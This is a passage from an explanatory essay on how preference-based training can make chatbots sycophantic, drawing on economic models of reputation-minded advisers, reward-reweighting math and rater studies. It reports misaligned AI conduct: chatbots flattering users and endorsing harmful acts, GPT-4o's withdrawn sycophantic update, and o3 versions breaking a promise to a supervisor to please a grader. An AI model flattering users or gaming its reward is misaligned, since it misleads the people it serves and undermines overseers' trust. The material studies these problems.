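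An earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002), models an adviser whose evidence varies continuously in strength. The adviser can send at most two distinct messages, which convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. The paper opens with an encyclopaedia's remark that economists predict the direction of events better than their size. If the prior leans heavily enough one way, the adviser cannot convey even the direction.

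In equilibrium the evaluator knows what each message means, so her estimates are right on average and the only harm is lost information. An evaluator who takes reports at face value is worse off, because she treats reports that lean towards the expected answer as the adviser's raw evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that the adviser's temptation to shade can explain actual reports when evaluators aren't fully rational. They also calculate that extra payments could restore honesty by offsetting the gain from each small lie, and that these payments could be cheaper if they depended on the outcome as well as the report.

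### Advisers who know how good they are

An experienced adviser may have a fair idea of his own ability. Suppose the employee with the doubtful deal knows whether his signals are 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss. The deal again has an 80% chance of closing, and his signal points to collapse. An able employee now puts the chance of closing at 31%, so he expects to be right if he predicts collapse. A weak employee learns nothing from the signal, so his estimate stays at 80%.

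If the boss expected each employee to predict the outcome he thought likelier, only able employees would predict collapse. The prediction would then prove ability even if the deal closed, so weak employees would start making it too. In the most informative equilibrium, able employees always report their signals, while weak ones report a signal of collapse only about 38% of the time in this example. The boss learns something from a prediction of collapse, whereas she learned nothing when the employee didn't know his own ability. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, advisers who know how good they are convey some information whatever the prior.

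This knowledge can also reverse the temptation. Able advisers put more weight on their own evidence, so their estimates are usually further from the prior. If the boss expects the employee to state his final estimate and takes it at face value, he can look abler by exaggerating it. If she expects him to report his raw evidence, he still wants to shade it towards the expected answer, though in some of the examples an abler adviser wants to do so less. A rational boss discounts exaggerated estimates too, so neither temptation produces full honesty. Able advisers often sound more cautious than they are, because they have to use the same messages as weaker ones.

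### Advisers judged on their motives

In all these models, being right improves an adviser's reputation, but it may not when the evaluator is unsure about the adviser's motives. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. A racist would also advise against affirmative action, so the scientist may recommend it to avoid looking racist. A policymaker who understands this can't rely on the recommendation.

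In each of the model's two rounds, an adviser receives a signal about which of two equally likely states is true, and the decision maker acts on the advice and then learns the state. A good adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants. A biased one always wants to push the action in the same direction. In one of Morris's applications, a financial adviser may want the client to buy, whatever the evidence, in order to unload surplus stock.

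Suppose the client thinks the adviser equally likely to be good or biased, and both kinds have signals that are 75% accurate. The good adviser is honest, and the biased one always recommends buying. The client then draws these conclusions:

| Recommendation | What happens to the stock | Probability that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | It does well | 43% |
| Buy | It does badly | 20% |
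| Don't buy | It does well | 100% |
| Don't buy | It does badly | 100% |

An adviser's reputation falls when it correctly recommends buying, because biased advisers are more likely to make that recommendation, while mistakenly recommending against buying proves its good faith.

Even without vanity, a good adviser has reason to care about its reputation, because clients give more weight to advice from someone they trust. On hearing "buy" in the second round, a client who trusts the adviser completely will raise the probability that a stock is good from 50% to 75%, while one who sees only a 43% chance that the adviser is good will raise it to 57%. A good adviser may therefore withhold a true statement in the first round so that the client will listen in the second. If the later decision matters enough compared with the present one, the first-round advice conveys no information.

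In Morris's model, when advisers care enough about looking good, the client can no longer tell good advisers from biased ones. As good advisers say "don't buy" more often, the client learns less about the stock from hearing it, so saying it falsely does less harm to the present decision. Recommending a purchase damages an adviser's reputation more and persuades the client less, so biased advisers have less reason to do it. Eventually the client learns nothing from the advice of either kind.

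Trying to learn about advisers' motives may restrain the biased ones and help the client identify them, but it may also silence good ones. Morris calls these the discipline, sorting and political correctness effects. Any of the three can outweigh the others, so whether the client should try depends on the case.

The result also depends on the client knowing which way a biased adviser would lean, and on the adviser being unable to prove what signal it saw. If the adviser could prove this afterwards, concern for reputation could enforce honesty. Honesty is also possible if a bad adviser would want the opposite of whatever suits the client, because no particular recommendation is then suspect. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) identifies circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the politically incorrect position to protect their reputation.

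### A laboratory test

Economists have applied these models to financial analysts, politicians and, in Gentzkow and Shapiro's work, the news media. Researchers can rarely test the models cleanly with data from real advisers, because they can't see the private evidence behind a report. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023) solved this problem in *Looking into Crystal Balls* by producing the evidence themselves.

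The experiment used balls with a coloured core hidden inside a coloured shell. The core represented the truth, and the shell was the adviser's signal. In one urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other the shell's colour was random. The adviser saw the shell without knowing which urn the ball came from, and reported a colour to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The adviser earned up to one euro a round in proportion to that estimate, and the evaluator earned more for an accurate estimate.

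Blue was always the more likely core. Advisers had to report blue shells truthfully but could choose, before seeing each ball, to report an orange shell as blue. The two urns were equally likely, so the adviser's expected ability was 0.5 and the limit for honesty was a prior of 75%. The researchers tested one prior on each side of that limit, 60% and 80%.

Meloso and colleagues recruited 94 people for the sessions with human evaluators. Once advisers had experience with the task, they chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when the prior was 60%, and 37% of the time when it was 80%. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts. But slightly more than half of the plans were dishonest even at 60%, where honesty was a possible equilibrium. Those choices were not clearly irrational, because evaluators' actual judgments made the two plans almost equally profitable at that prior. At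 80%, lying was clearly more profitable.

The averages also combine different types of advisers. About 41% lied most of the time at both priors, and 15% switched from mostly honest to mostly dishonest as the prior rose. Another 30% were mostly honest at both, even though this cost them money when the prior was 80%, which suggests that they disliked lying. The experiment couldn't show whether advisers exaggerate or contradict the expected answer to stand out, because they could lie only towards blue.

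Evaluators ranked the combinations of report and outcome in the right order, but they misjudged when to trust advisers. The table compares their average estimates after a blue report with what a perfect statistician would have estimated, knowing how often advisers lied.

| Prior | Core | Correct probability of the informative urn | Evaluators' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Blue | 57% | 54% |
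| 60% | Orange | 40% | 35% |
| 80% | Blue | 55% | 56% |
| 80% | Orange | 44% | 30% |

The largest error came at the 80% prior, where evaluators punished wrong blue reports much too harshly. Advisers lied more in that condition, so a blue report revealed less about the adviser's information and a mistake should have mattered less. But the evaluators' estimates implied that they thought advisers were more honest at 80% than at 60%. Meloso and colleagues show that this pattern fits evaluators who mistake accuracy for honesty. When 80% of the cores are blue, an adviser who always reports blue is usually right, so these evaluators take the adviser to be honest.

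This mistake made lying less attractive, because a wrong blue report hurt the adviser more than it should have. But the effect was mainly at the 80% prior, where lying was still the better strategy. The researchers suggest that organisations could use this mistake by drawing more attention to whether experts' past predictions came true. They also recommend trusting experts more when the outcome is uncertain, since advisers are then more willing to report contrary evidence.

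Further sessions replaced the human evaluators with computer programs. One program always calculated its estimate as if advisers were honest. At the 60% prior, where honesty was the best response to such trust, truthful plans rose by 17 percentage points to about 66%. At the 80% prior, where a trusting evaluator is easy to exploit, advisers behaved as they had with humans. Like this program, a reward model applies a rule that usually stays fixed while the chatbot trains, but the program checked each report against the truth, which a reward model often can't do.

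The other program started with no firm estimate of advisers' honesty and learned from experience. Advisers treated it much as they treated people, even at the 60% prior, where honesty initially earned a slightly higher reward. Inexperienced advisers lied 46% of the time, which gave the program little evidence for trusting advisers more, so the reward for honesty stayed small.

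## What in preference-based training plays the part of a career?

The people who played advisers in Meloso and colleagues' experiment wanted the money and could work out which report would earn it. A chatbot can end up giving similar reports without wanting anything. If the reward model tends to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, training makes agreement more common. The chatbot may then agree only because similar answers scored well in the past, unlike an employee who flatters the boss to get a promotion.

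Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In its example, rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens the routines that recognise trash and put it away, whether or not the system values the reward itself.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) extends the comparison with evolution to a "lineage" of copies of an AI system, such as successive versions of a product, which people keep or discard according to how the copies act. This selection can favour behaviour that no copy would choose for its own survival. Suppose people reward agreement in 70% of generations and correction in the rest, all copies in a generation face the same conditions, and unrewarded copies leave no successors. A copy that wanted to survive would always agree. But a lineage whose copies all agree dies out the first time people reward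 correction, and a lineage grows fastest in the long run if each copy agrees 70% of the time. Chatbot training averages scores over many answers instead of wiping out whole generations, so it gives no such advantage to mixing agreement with correction, and its effect is easier to calculate.

### What training aims for

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard objective of preference-based training. For each request, the developers look for the model that maximises

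average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, base model).

The base model is the chatbot before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model. It is the average of ln(trained probability / base probability) over the trained model's answers. The number β sets how strongly training pushes for reward. When β is small, the penalty for moving away from the base model is large, so the chatbot changes little.

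At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − (1/β) × ln(trained probability / base probability) must be the same for every answer, which gives

trained probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z.

Z is the base model's average of exp(β × reward), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

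Suppose a patient insists on having Vorliera syndrome, the invented disease from the first section, and the base model agrees in 30% of its answers. Every answer that agrees has a reward of 1 and every answer that corrects the patient has a reward of 0. The reward gap is therefore 1, which is what a reward model would learn if raters preferred the agreeing answer 73% of the time. The formula then simplifies to

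odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap).

Agreement rises from 30% to 54% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 2. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, so at β = 1 the reward gap changes the chatbot's answers as much as evidence that is 2.7 times as likely if the patient is right as if they are wrong.

If the base model is already nearly sure of the correct answer, the same reward gap does much less:

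| Agreement before training | Reward gap | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 54% | 76% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 30% | −1 | 14% | 5.5% |
| 99% | −1 | 97% | 93% |

The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a reward for correcting the user works slowly if the base model nearly always agrees, because the chatbot rarely produces a correction for the algorithm to reinforce. The percentages in the first column also have to describe the base model's answers to a request that includes the patient's claim, because a model that is 99% sure when asked a neutral question may be less sure when the claim is included.

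### When agreement grows

Real answers don't fall into two groups with one score each, because some corrections are clumsy and some are excellent. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that allows for this. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the base model's answers. Agreement grows if the answers with high rewards include more than their share of agreeing ones. The same formula works for any other habit that someone can measure in an answer, such as length or overconfidence.

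If the base model agrees with probability p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers and the same average among corrections. In the example this is 0.21 × 1.72, and dividing by Z, which is 1.52, gives the rise of 24 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model is equally likely to agree or correct, and close to zero when it almost always does one or the other.

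When β is small, only the average rewards matter, so agreement grows if the reward gap is positive. Stronger optimisation can reverse this, because the exponential gives increasing weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. Corrections average 0.3, so the reward gap is 0.7. With β = 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 34%. With β = 2, it falls to 7%, because the corrections that score 3 now receive most of the weight. Conversely, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make strong optimisation increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average.

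Developers can also use a reward model without changing the chatbot's weights. In "best-of-N" selection, the chatbot writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny gap can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction, a chatbot that agrees in 30% of the answers it writes will show the user an agreeing answer 76% of the time when N is 4.

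### How raters' bias gets into the reward

Optimisation can only amplify a reward gap that already exists. To find where the gap comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs in the reward model's training data, in which the rater chooses between an answer that agrees with the false belief and one that corrects it. They average the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer over all the mixed pairs. If the usual preference formula describes raters correctly and there is enough data, this average equals the reward gap.

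Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating a positive gap. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model will slightly favour corrections on average, and light training on its scores will reduce sycophancy. How often raters choose the agreeing answer is therefore an imperfect guide to what training will do.

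The formula may also describe raters badly, for example if they prefer one answer to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of such preferences in which the average log-odds favour agreement but the learned reward favours correction. They also show that a strong enough bias towards agreement makes the learned reward favour agreement despite such errors. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model misses them by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. That corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 55.5% of the time in every pair.

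This bias favours whichever side of a debate the user is on. Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user about a tax, whether the user supports or opposes it. Adding more users from both sides to the data won't remove the bias, because the reward model can learn to reward agreement on any topic.

### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions from existing benchmarks. In some conversations the user suggested a wrong answer, adding "but I'm really not sure". In others the user challenged the chatbot's answer by asking whether it was sure. For each conversation, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models that were trained on human comparisons and had about 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights.

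The average reward was higher for agreement than for correction in roughly 30–40% of the conversations. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, so size didn't help within this range. In most conversations the correction had the higher average reward, and the theory predicts that training against these reward models would make the chatbot less sycophantic in those cases.

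The researchers checked that prediction with best-of-N selection, using answers from a different chatbot. As N grew, agreement became more common where the measured gap was positive and rarer where it was negative. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and pick the answers, so the two were likely to be related. Still, the result shows that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict how selection changes the rate of agreement in another's.

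They also compared that chatbot with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic. This is weaker evidence for the theory because they used an existing public version, whose training reward was not necessarily the one whose gaps they had measured.

Part of the measured gap may reflect style. A chatbot told to support the user may write more warmly or confidently, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Some of the questions were also odd tests of accuracy. In one of the three randomly chosen example conversations, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

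### The agreement penalty

If developers can't remove the bias from raters' choices, they could subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. On requests with a false belief, every agreeing answer loses

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

from its reward, where m₁ is the base model's average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among corrections. If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, there is no penalty. The idea resembles the extra payments that Ottaviani and Sørensen considered for offsetting an adviser's gain from each small lie.

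In the Vorliera example the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with a few excellent corrections, the reward gap is 0.7, but the penalty at β = 0.5 is only 0.4 because the excellent corrections already offset part of the bias. The penalty lowers the probability of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so training can still make both agreeing answers and corrections clearer or better organised. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more than the base model does, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model ordinary training would produce.

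The guarantee is modest, since a base model that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time will keep doing so. Calculating a separate penalty for every request would also take too much computation, so the practical version applies one penalty to all requests with false beliefs. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on particular requests.

Developers would need to know which beliefs are false, at least during training, and to have a detector that recognises agreement. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier or a "probe" that reads the chatbot's internal activity. Any of these will make mistakes, especially when an answer agrees through selective framing, and training may teach the chatbot to exploit those mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy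 in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### A rival account: mistaken beliefs about what earns approval

On this account, training increases sycophancy only if the reward favours agreement. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that sycophancy can persist even when honesty earns more approval. They use an idea from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, who study people who learn from experience but can't conceive of the true explanation. Such people adopt the best-fitting explanation they can conceive of and act on it. Their actions determine what evidence they see, so the mistake may persist.

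In the model, an adviser either agrees with a false belief or corrects it, and the evaluator then approves or disapproves. Agreement wins approval with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. The adviser wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1, so that if agreement succeeds with probability θ, honesty must succeed with probability 1 − θ. It can't imagine an evaluator who usually likes both answers, or neither. If it agrees in a fraction π of its answers, the estimate that best fits its experience is

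θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H).

It then chooses to agree if θ is above 0.5.

Suppose evaluators approve of agreement 70% of the time and honesty 80% of the time. An adviser that always agrees gets approval 70% of the time, so it estimates that honesty would get approval only 30% of the time and keeps agreeing. An adviser that always tells the truth gets approval 80% of the time and keeps telling the truth. An adviser that does some of each settles into agreeing if it starts out agreeing more than 60% of the time, and into honesty if it starts out below that.

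If agreement and honesty both usually fail to win approval, the adviser keeps switching between them. For example, if agreement wins approval 20% of the time and honesty 40%, then after a run of agreement the adviser estimates that honesty would succeed 80% of the time and switches. After a run of honesty, it estimates that agreement would succeed 60% of the time and switches back.

Honesty is the only lasting outcome if honest answers win approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time. For an adviser with a correct model, honesty would only need to win approval more often than agreement does (p_H > p_S). Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement, and conclude that developers should shape what a model can believe as well as what it is rewarded for.

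The researchers tested the prediction on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. A user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose to "agree" or "correct", then received a satisfaction score of 0 or 1. The researchers varied each action's success rate over a 10-by-10 grid and ran 50 rounds at a time, showing the model its last ten choices and scores. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicts that honesty is the only lasting outcome. Results varied widely when both actions usually succeeded, and the models switched actions most often when both usually failed.

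A much simpler rule, repeating an action after a success and changing it after a failure, would produce a similar pattern. A model following that rule would also switch often when both actions usually fail, even without any theory of what evaluators like. The models were also instructed to maximise the satisfaction score and to look at what had earned it. The experiment changed only the text given to each model, not its weights, so it shows how models adapt within a conversation, which may differ from how training changes them.

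The trap disappears in the usual kind of preference data. When a rater compares an agreeing answer with a correction, the rater picks one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The adviser's assumption is then correct, and its estimate is right however often it agrees. The trap could matter more for separate ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, because most users may approve of both kinds. Even there, sycophancy can persist without a mistaken belief, because a model that almost always agrees produces few corrections for the algorithm to reinforce, as the last row of the earlier table shows. The reward-gap account explains this with fewer assumptions and uses a quantity that developers can measure before training.

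### How far a trained model resembles an employee

In the yes-men model, a firm accepts slanted reports because it has to pay for effort. A chatbot needs no incentive to work, and it has learned most of what it knows before any rater judges it. Developers could therefore weaken the incentive without making its knowledge less accurate. But this would make the chatbot less useful, because the same reward also teaches it to be clear and to follow instructions. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 in the Vorliera example limits the rise in agreement to 41%, but it also halves the push towards every other quality that raters like. Unlike the firm, which has to balance honesty against effort, developers have to balance reducing agreement against keeping the chatbot generally useful.

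A developer can commit to a reward rule more easily than an employer can. A manager may misreport her own estimate to avoid paying a bonus, but a reward model applies the same rule to every answer, and training can change the chatbot whether or not it believes a promise. A developer could therefore use a few lines of code to implement a complicated contract that no firm would trust a manager to carry out.

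But the contracts in the economic models also depend on advisers telling the truth when they gain nothing from lying. A trained model does this only if its base model was already honest, because the reweighting formula leaves the relative probabilities of two equally rewarded answers unchanged from the base model. A chatbot that started out agreeing twice as often as it corrected would still do so if both were rewarded equally, which is the equivalent of a fixed wage.

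Developers also have far more control over an adviser's information than an employer has over an employee's. A developer can delete the user's opinion from a training request, or reverse it, and compare the answers, while a manager can't make an employee forget what the manager thinks. This control mostly ends once the adviser is in use, because users then write their own requests.

An employee usually has one boss to study, while a chatbot's reward combines the judgments of many raters. Whether this protects against sycophancy depends on why raters like agreement. They may prefer answers that match their own opinions, or answers that sound supportive of the user even when they think the user is wrong.

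Suppose 20% of people hold a misconception, and everyone picks the answer that matches their own belief 90% of the time. If randomly chosen people rate answers given to a user with the misconception, they prefer the answer that agrees with the user only 26% of the time. With β = 1, training then reduces the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 13%. If users rate the answers to their own questions, they prefer agreement 90% of the time, and training raises the model's rate from 30% to 79%. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' own ratings will produce more sycophantic models for this reason, but didn't test it. Independent raters would do less to counter the second motive, since a rater can find an answer supportive without sharing the user's belief.

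The least certain part of the comparison with an employee is whether the chatbot has any idea of its evaluator. An employee predicts what the boss thinks, but a chatbot could have learned only a habit of agreeing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the difference by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. They further trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If the model has only a habit, both copies should act alike.

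The researchers then made each copy choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader more in neutral matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little during training.

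By the end of this run, the model acted like an employee who has found out what the boss wants. The finding may not apply to ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues tested coding, where automatic checks clearly show what earns reward, and they suggest that a model could reason about graders there but rely on simpler habits of pleasing users in chat. A model can also be affected by its grader without mentioning it. They report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the request didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic suppressed a similar representation in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

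A habit of agreeing and a plan to please the grader can look identical during training, since both earn the same reward. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that the two can still lead to very different outcomes once the system is in use. It also concedes that the model, which predicts an AI's motives from the behaviour that training selects, leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change those motives. An employee who flatters the boss to get promoted may stop when the boss retires. A chatbot with only a habit of agreeing would go on agreeing with users whose approval can no longer affect it, until further training changed the habit. A chatbot that is trying to please a grader may change its answers as soon as its beliefs about the grader change.

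## Do the people who rate answers reward agreement?

Training makes a chatbot more agreeable only if the reward favours agreement, and the reward usually comes from people's choices between answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 such choices from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They found a small preference for answers that match the user's views.

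### What raters chose

The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from these comparisons. It correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters preferred it. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal, and raters also favoured truthful answers. An answer that wins 56% of the time has a reward 0.24 higher than its rival's. By the formula in the previous section, a chatbot that agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers would then do so in 35% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 5. Even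 a slight bias among raters could therefore matter if developers optimise hard enough.

That calculation assumes that raters reward agreement with false beliefs as much as any other agreement. They may not, because an answer can also agree with a user by confirming something true or following a stated taste. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested false beliefs separately, using 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the reply was a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, or agreement. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

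The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

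These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. So their mistakes probably came more from failing to recognise a persuasive falsehood than from wanting to hear their own opinions. Much like Prendergast's manager, they had to judge advice without knowing the truth.

The reward model's mistakes carried over into the answers it selected. Sharma and colleagues instructed a chatbot to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth chose. The reward model did better when the conversation it scored began with a request for truthful answers, so it could evidently detect some of the falsehoods but didn't penalise them enough by default.

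### What happened to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was the company's own early assessment, and because several things changed at once, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode still fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that models become more sycophantic when users rate the answers to their own questions.

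Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. A small group had tried it and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good, although none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company had concluded from early usage, internal signals and further user feedback that the model wasn't behaving acceptably.

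A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the fuller account, the company said it would test for sycophancy before each release, let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials went well, and take its expert testers' impressions more seriously. Most of these changes add a check on users' approval without making that approval less biased.

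### When people judge advice about themselves

Users may be especially likely to reward agreement when the advice concerns their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's behaviour seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. When given statements describing harmful or illegal conduct, the models endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

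The comparison with humans needs some care. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so human approval on those posts was zero by design. The human answers to the other advice questions came from Reddit users and professional columnists, who write for an audience as well as for the person asking. Part of the gap between humans and models may reflect who judges the adviser.

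Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some imagined themselves in a written dilemma, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic models more and preferred them.

The earlier preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports how large these preferences were in two of the experiments. In the live conversations, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Their trust in the chatbot's competence and morals was 8% to 9% higher.

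But the researchers compared the sycophantic chatbot with an unusually harsh one. They had instructed the harsh chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and the sycophantic one to treat them as justified. People who prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that condemns them may not prefer it to a fair one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment in which 500 participants talked with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one challenged them, and one presented several perspectives without taking a side. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging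 chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

In another of the study's experiments, the 391 participants rated the affirming chatbot above the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel validated, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. This suggests that they were not simply mistaking agreement for useful information. They seem to value agreement for its own sake, unlike the manager in Prendergast's model, who pays for it even though she doesn't enjoy it. Training a chatbot on these users' ratings would therefore reward agreement more directly.

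People still prefer agreement when the alternative is a neutral chatbot, but some of the harm from agreement may not appear in that comparison. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the affirming chatbot didn't increase participants' blame of the other person in a conflict, or reduce their willingness to consider that person's perspective, compared with a conversation with the neutral one. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the results suggest that the harsh chatbot may account for some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

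### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They recruited 1,510 people and gave each of them ten of 30 decision problems that economists and other social scientists often study. The problems included investing money, estimating a tax bill and rating a public policy. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent would double, but it had a 10% chance of getting lost.

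On each problem, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, talked for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one whose instructions encouraged it to make them confident in their leaning. The condition was random, and each participant went through all three on different problems. Conversations usually started with a message telling the chatbot which way the participant leaned.

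The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and in each of the 30 problems it flattered and agreed with participants on average. Yet it moved them away from their leanings. Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. Talking with the ordinary chatbot reduced this difference by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimated effect was a reduction in 25 of the 30 problems.

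Few experts expected this. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further apart.

Slanted advice can have this effect if people have already thought of the arguments on their own side. Suppose a participant leans towards sending the stranger a large amount and has thought of four reasons for doing so and none against. The chatbot gives five reasons for and three against, roughly the average balance in the experiment. The participant already had four of the five supporting reasons, so the conversation adds one new reason for sending the money and three for keeping it.

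Conlon and Schwardmann favour this kind of explanation. On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that it told them something useful. But the slant still did harm. With the more sycophantic chatbot, about 77% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning, up from 62% with the ordinary one, and participants' choices were no longer significantly closer together than without a chatbot.

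Participants didn't want the extra sycophancy either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. This last answer had consequences, because a few participants got the chatbot they asked for. The differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but all three favor the less sycophantic chatbot.

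### How both results could hold

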